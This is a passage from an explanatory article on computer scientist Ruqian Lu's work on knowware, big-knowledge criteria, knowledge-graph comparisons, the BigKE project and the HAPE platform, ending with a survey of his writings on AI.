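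Lu says less about incentives, which look like at least as big a problem. A company that sells a new edition of its tax program every year has little reason to let customers plug in a competitor's tax module. And nobody will write modules for a standard interface until enough programs support it.

There is little evidence that knowware was adopted. In 2007 Lu wrote that "we cannot yet buy a knowware for you from the market". A year later Lu and Jin acknowledged that software engineering based on knowware was technically incomplete and had not been tested in engineering practice or industry. dblp lists eight publications by Lu with "knowware" in the title, dated from 2005 to 2012. The last is about building a library from web documents. The index omits at least one overview chapter, *Knowware-Based Software Engineering*, but the research seems to have declined without producing a market.

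Some of what Lu wanted was already common under other names. Antivirus companies, for example, distributed new virus definitions separately from their scanning programs well before 2005. But a company's definitions usually work only in its own scanner, so they resemble Lu's replaceable knowledge base more than knowware.

### Are model weights knowware?

The weights of a language model, the numbers it learns in training, are a more recent candidate for knowware, and some developers let anyone download them. This comparison is not Lu's, but he lists artificial neural networks, along with rules and logic programs, among the forms that knowledge in knowware can take. Weights therefore aren't ruled out just because people can't read them.

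| Condition | Do downloadable weights meet it? |
|---|---|
| Read-only knowledge module | Partly. They stay fixed in normal use, but they hold language skills and trained behaviour as well as knowledge. |
| No control program | Yes. A separate program runs the calculations. |
| Independent | Mostly. Several programs can run the same weights, on different makes of chip. |
| Commercial | Sometimes. Many are free, and some licences restrict commercial use. |
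| Suitable for computers | Yes. |
| Standard | Partly. There are common file formats, but the program must support the model's particular design. |
| Documented | Partly. Developers usually supply a version name, a licence and test results, but they can't list what the model knows. |
| Embeddable | Yes. |

Model weights meet the formal conditions fairly well, and better than an ordinary knowledge base does. In the tax example, however, nobody can simply replace last year's rate with this year's. Further training may change other answers and may not reliably remove the old rate. The same file also mixes tax law with chemistry and grammar, and Lu invented knowware to avoid that sort of mixture.

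A simpler solution is to give the model the current tax rules as text along with the question, without changing its weights. The weights then act more like the shell, and the text changes with the law. Ordinary language also largely serves as the standard interface that Lu's industry never got. However, a model may misapply a rule that an expert system would apply exactly.

Wang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *新一代知识工程* ("New-generation knowledge engineering"), report on a China Computer Federation meeting about combining language models with explicit stores of knowledge to get the benefits of both. They write that explicit knowledge can reduce a model's fabrications and make its reasoning easier to explain. But it is expensive to build, often incomplete, and worse than a language model at generalising to new cases.

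## Big knowledge and his public statements on AI

By the mid-2010s the largest knowledge bases held billions of facts, and programs had collected most of them. Lu, who had spent decades working on how to get knowledge into computers, asked with his colleagues how large and reliable a body of knowledge must be to count as "big knowledge", and what software it would need.

### What makes knowledge big

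They modelled their definition of big knowledge on that of big data. In 2001 Doug Laney described big data by its volume, velocity and variety, and others later added veracity and value. A supermarket chain's till records fit that description, but a program can't reason with them as they stand. Suppose someone mines the records and finds that customers who give up cow's milk usually switch to oat milk. "Oat milk can replace cow's milk" is a piece of knowledge, and a program could combine it with facts about lactose to advise a customer who can't digest lactose.

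Lu, Fei and colleagues (2019), in *HAPE*, argue that mining of this kind has replaced experts as the main source of new knowledge. The phrase "big knowledge" was not new, since Kevin Murphy had used it in the title of a 2013 conference talk. But they could find hardly anything on its essential properties before Lu, Xiaolong Jin and three other colleagues wrote *A Study on Big Knowledge and Its Engineering Issues* (2019). That paper defines big knowledge as a massive set of structured elements, such as concepts, entities and rules, with five properties:

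| Criterion | Rough minimum |
|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge elements, above all concepts | 100,000 concepts |
| 2. Connections between them | 1 million relations |
| 3. Clean data that can be turned into more knowledge | 1 million resources |
| 4. Cases that show the knowledge is applicable | 10 million visits |
| 5. Confidence in the knowledge | 80% reliable |

Only the first, second and fifth criteria are strictly necessary. If the store also has a large set of tools for processing its contents (criterion 6), it is a big knowledge system. An advanced system must also grow and renew itself continuously (7), cover every kind of subject (8), and be consistent (9) and complete (10).

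Criteria 8 and 9 are in tension. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more on a sphere. A knowledge base that simply stores both statements contains a contradiction, so a program could derive any conclusion from it. To avoid this, Lu and his colleagues borrow the idea of "possible worlds" from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. One item can belong to several worlds and have a different value in each. Together the worlds must cover the whole knowledge base, each must be consistent, and at least one must be big enough to meet criteria 1, 2 and 5. Without the last condition, a designer could pass the test by putting each fact in its own world.

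Checking a store of billions of facts for consistency seems impractical. If the rules are as expressive as first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they are consistent. The 2019 HAPE paper checks only the first five criteria.

### Fourteen knowledge graphs

The group applied the definition to knowledge graphs, which store knowledge as networks of things and the relations between them. Each fact is a triple, such as (Zhang Yimou, director of, *Red Sorghum*). To qualify, a concept-based graph needs 100,000 concepts (general categories such as "film") and 1 million facts, while an entity-based graph needs 10 million entities (individual things such as *Red Sorghum*) and 1 billion facts. In both cases, random checks should find at least 90% of the facts correct.

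Eight of the fourteen graphs qualified, counting different versions of the same graph separately. These are some of the results:

| Graph | Concepts | Entities | Facts | Precision | Classified as big? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 2,000 | 44 million | 3.1 billion | 99% | Yes, by entities |
| Google Knowledge Graph | – | 570 million | 70 billion | 88% | Yes, by entities |
| Knowledge Vault | – | 45 million | 1.6 billion | 90% | Yes, by entities |
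| OpenKN | 10,000 | 20 million | 2.2 billion | – | Yes, by entities |
| Probase | 5.4 million | – | 20.8 million | 92.8% | Yes, by concepts |
| YAGO2 | 350,000 | 10 million | 120 million | 95% | Yes, by concepts |
| YAGO3 | – | 45 million | 540 million | 99% | No |
| DBpedia | – | 4.58 million | 3 billion | 99% | No |
| Wikidata | – | 15 million | 43 million | 99% | No |

Freebase, a public graph that Google acquired in 2010, qualifies by entities. It has more than four times the required number of entities and three times the required number of facts, and its precision is well above 90%. With about 2,000 concepts, it is far too small to qualify by concepts. The comparison has no figures for clean data or visits, so criteria 3 and 4 did not affect the result. Freebase would now fail as an advanced system because it no longer meets criterion 7, continuous growth. Google froze it in 2015 and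 closed it the next year.

Freebase is also the only one of the four entity-based graphs that clearly passes. Google's graph misses the precision threshold by two points, and OpenKN has no precision figure. Knowledge Vault's 90% precision applies to only about 270 million of its facts, roughly a quarter of the billion required. Missing figures also count against other graphs. YAGO3 is larger than YAGO2, which qualifies by its number of concepts, but the table has no concept count for YAGO3.

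The thresholds are fairly arbitrary. Lu and his colleagues estimated them from existing examples and then used them to classify graphs of the same sort. They give no reason to think that anything changes when a graph grows from nine million entities to ten million. Such figures also date quickly. The Wikidata figures are from 2014, and Wikidata has since passed 100 million entities and a billion facts.

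Precision probably matters more than size for reasoning. If 99% of Freebase's facts are correct, about 31 million are wrong. If a program draws a conclusion from five facts and errors are independent, all five are correct about 95% of the time at 99% precision, but only 59% of the time at the 90% threshold.

### The BigKE project

Lu's work on big knowledge overlapped with a national research project called BigKE, short for "big-data knowledge engineering". According to *Knowledge Engineering with Big Data (BigKE)* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the project began in July 2016 with funding from the Ministry of Science and Technology and several other agencies. The paper's subtitle calls it a "grand project", which slightly overstates its scale, since its budget of 45 million yuan (nearly 7 million US dollars at the time) averaged 3 million yuan for each of the 15 institutions over four and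 a half years.

BigKE was meant to deal with knowledge scattered in fragments across many sources. A system first extracts the fragments and keeps learning as new ones arrive. It then fuses them into a larger structure, and finally guides each user through it according to their needs.

*大数据知识工程发展现状及展望* ("Development and prospect of big data knowledge engineering"; Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from computer science teaching. One fragment explains linear lists and another stacks. A student has to understand lists before stacks, and once the system has found this relation, it can put the two fragments in order. With enough such relations, it can plan an order of study for a whole subject. Zheng Qinghua and Liu Jun had also helped write the first BigKE paper in 2015.

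Their team at Xi'an Jiaotong University calls the resulting structure a "knowledge forest", which has a tree of subtopics for each topic and paths between the trees. A student who looks up universal gravitation gets related topics and a suggested order of study instead of a list of web pages. The team used the method in an online training system that has taught more than 40,000 people from over 100 countries. These figures show that the system works at scale, but not that its students learned more than they would have with a search engine.

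Zheng, Liu and colleagues also defended explicit knowledge against deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They thought such networks struggled with multi-step reasoning and couldn't explain their answers well enough for fields like medicine. The first objection is much weaker now that language models work through long problems in mathematics and programming. The second still has some force, because a tax inspector who accuses a company of evasion needs a chain of evidence, and a knowledge graph can supply the facts and relations behind a conclusion.

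Lu's part in BigKE seems to have been mainly theoretical, though the only evidence is the author lists. Xindong Wu is the first author of all three papers that present the framework. Lu is fourteenth of fifteen authors on *Knowledge Engineering with Big Data* (2015), third of four on *From big data to big knowledge* (2016) and fifth of six on the 2017 paper. The BigKE project office at Hefei University of Technology recommends seven papers. Lu is an author of four of them and first author of only one, the 2019 study that defines big knowledge.

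### Heaven Ape

Lu and six colleagues then built HAPE, short for "Heaven Ape", a platform they described as the first big knowledge system to follow the ten criteria.

They were dissatisfied with existing knowledge graphs because these were little more than enormous collections of triples. Users could ask only a few kinds of question, couldn't easily explore a subject in depth, and couldn't find out what had changed since their last visit.

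HAPE consists of a knowledge base, a browser for visitors, and an "operating system" that runs on the server and manages the knowledge. The browser side handles browsing, display, data mining and embedding, and the server side handles acquisition, evaluation, computation and management. Engineers program the two sides in JavaScript and Python. The group extended both languages with commands for handling knowledge, which a translator converts into ordinary JavaScript or Python. Managers, and even visitors, can therefore change what the platform does without rebuilding it.

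The knowledge base groups triples into larger units. The simplest is a pattern such as (X, director of, Y), which stands for all triples about who directed what. A more original unit is the snapshot, a summary that the browser makes on request. It is meant to improve on the infobox, the panel of key facts beside many Wikipedia articles. Articles on subjects such as mathematics and Impressionism often have no infobox, and most things have no article.

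To make a snapshot, the user chooses a set of entities, E, and two whole numbers, N and M. The distance between two entities is the smallest number of relations on any path between them. The snapshot contains everything within distance N of at least one member of E, plus the connections between members of E that are within distance M of each other. A snapshot of Zhang Yimou with N = 1 includes *Red Sorghum*, and increasing N to 2 adds the film's star, Gong Li.

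A snapshot needs no template, so it works for any entity in the graph. Lu and his colleagues say it shows an entity's most important features, but the definition selects only by distance from that entity. If every entity had 30 links, there could be 900 entities two steps away and 27,000 three steps away. A usable summary would also need a way to rank them.

For their experiment, Lu and colleagues converted a major part of DBpedia, a graph drawn mainly from Wikipedia, into HAPE's format. They report in their abstract that the prototype "works well in some application tests and provides acceptable efficiency", which is a modest result. DBpedia was an awkward choice because even the whole graph has less than half the entities that the group's own definition requires. They admit that it falls short, and say they chose it because it has enough facts and is easier to access than many other graphs.

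The experiment shows that the design can be built, but it is a weak test of whether the design can handle big knowledge. The group followed this work with a query language, B-SPARQL (2020), and another scheme for organising big knowledge, YABKO (2021).

There are some signs that other researchers noticed the group's work. Li Deyi and colleagues (2020), in *中国人工智能发展报告* ("Report on the development of AI in China"), listed three of the group's papers first in a reference list on knowledge engineering. But Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) organised their review of the field around their own three stages and did not use the ten criteria.

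### What Lu has said about AI

Lu has written much less about AI in general than about his own systems, and most of it is short and has several authors. The dblp index gives these as the main texts:

| Year | Text | Pages | Lu's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | *AI Research in China: 50 Years down the Road* | 3 | First of three |
| 2008 | *Artificial Intelligence in China* | 2 | Second of three |
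| 2008 | *AI in China: A Survey* | 7 | Last of eleven |
| 2011 | *A conversation with Professor Ruqian Lu et al.* | 3 | Last of six |
| 2022 | *Networked Knowledge and Complex Networks* | 18 | Third of five |
| 2023 | *On Computing Paradigms: Where Will Large Language Models Be Going* | 6 | Fourth of seven |
| 2024 | *To be intelligent or not to be?* | 12 | Sole author |

The 2006 article came out fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, the American summer meeting that gave AI its name. Lu wrote it with Daniel Zeng and Fei-Yue Wang, and the same three wrote the two-page piece that precedes the 2008 survey. The survey is a group effort, so its judgements can't be credited to Lu in particular. Its co-author Ruzhan Lu is a different person. The 2011 conversation, in the data-mining newsletter *SIGKDD Explorations*, is the nearest thing to an interview on the list, but the "et al." in its title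 suggests others were interviewed too.

Lu's group makes its clearest claims about what AI needs in the HAPE paper, on which he is the first of seven authors. One is that "without concepts there will be no knowledge", and another is that without connections between pieces of knowledge "there will be no reasoning at all". A program of this kind reasons by following links, so if nothing connects "erythrocyte" to "blood cell", it can't apply what it knows about blood cells to erythrocytes.

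This is right about knowledge graphs, but as a claim about AI in general it now looks too strong, at least if the concepts and connections have to be explicit. Language models reason without anyone giving them a list of concepts or a network of relations. Their weights may well contain such connections in a form people can't easily read, but the claim would then matter much less in practice, because engineers wouldn't have to build the network themselves.

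In 2022 Lu co-authored a paper that was more favourable to neural networks. *Networked Knowledge and Complex Networks* (Lü, Wen and colleagues, 2022) credits deep learning with "unique advantages" in acquiring and processing knowledge and stresses its part in the development of knowledge engineering. It still calls for an explicit structure, and proposes a framework that combines knowledge graphs with the mathematics of complex networks. The point about acquisition has since proved right, because language models can extract knowledge from text that nobody has edited for them. Lu was willing to sign the paper, but as he is the third of five authors, it is unclear how much of the wording is his.

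The 2023 paper on language models has seven authors, so its forecasts also can't be attributed to Lu alone. Xindong Wu is the first author, and the others include the data-mining researchers Vipin Kumar and Jie Tang.

Only the 2024 article has Lu as its sole author. Published at the height of public interest in language models, it continues his work on defining big knowledge. Its subtitle is "reflection and insights about big knowledge systems: definition, model and semantics", though the main title, adapted from *Hamlet*, could be taken as announcing a verdict on whether machines can be intelligent.

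A Chinese-language web search for interviews with Lu found no statement by him on AI's social effects, risks or regulation.
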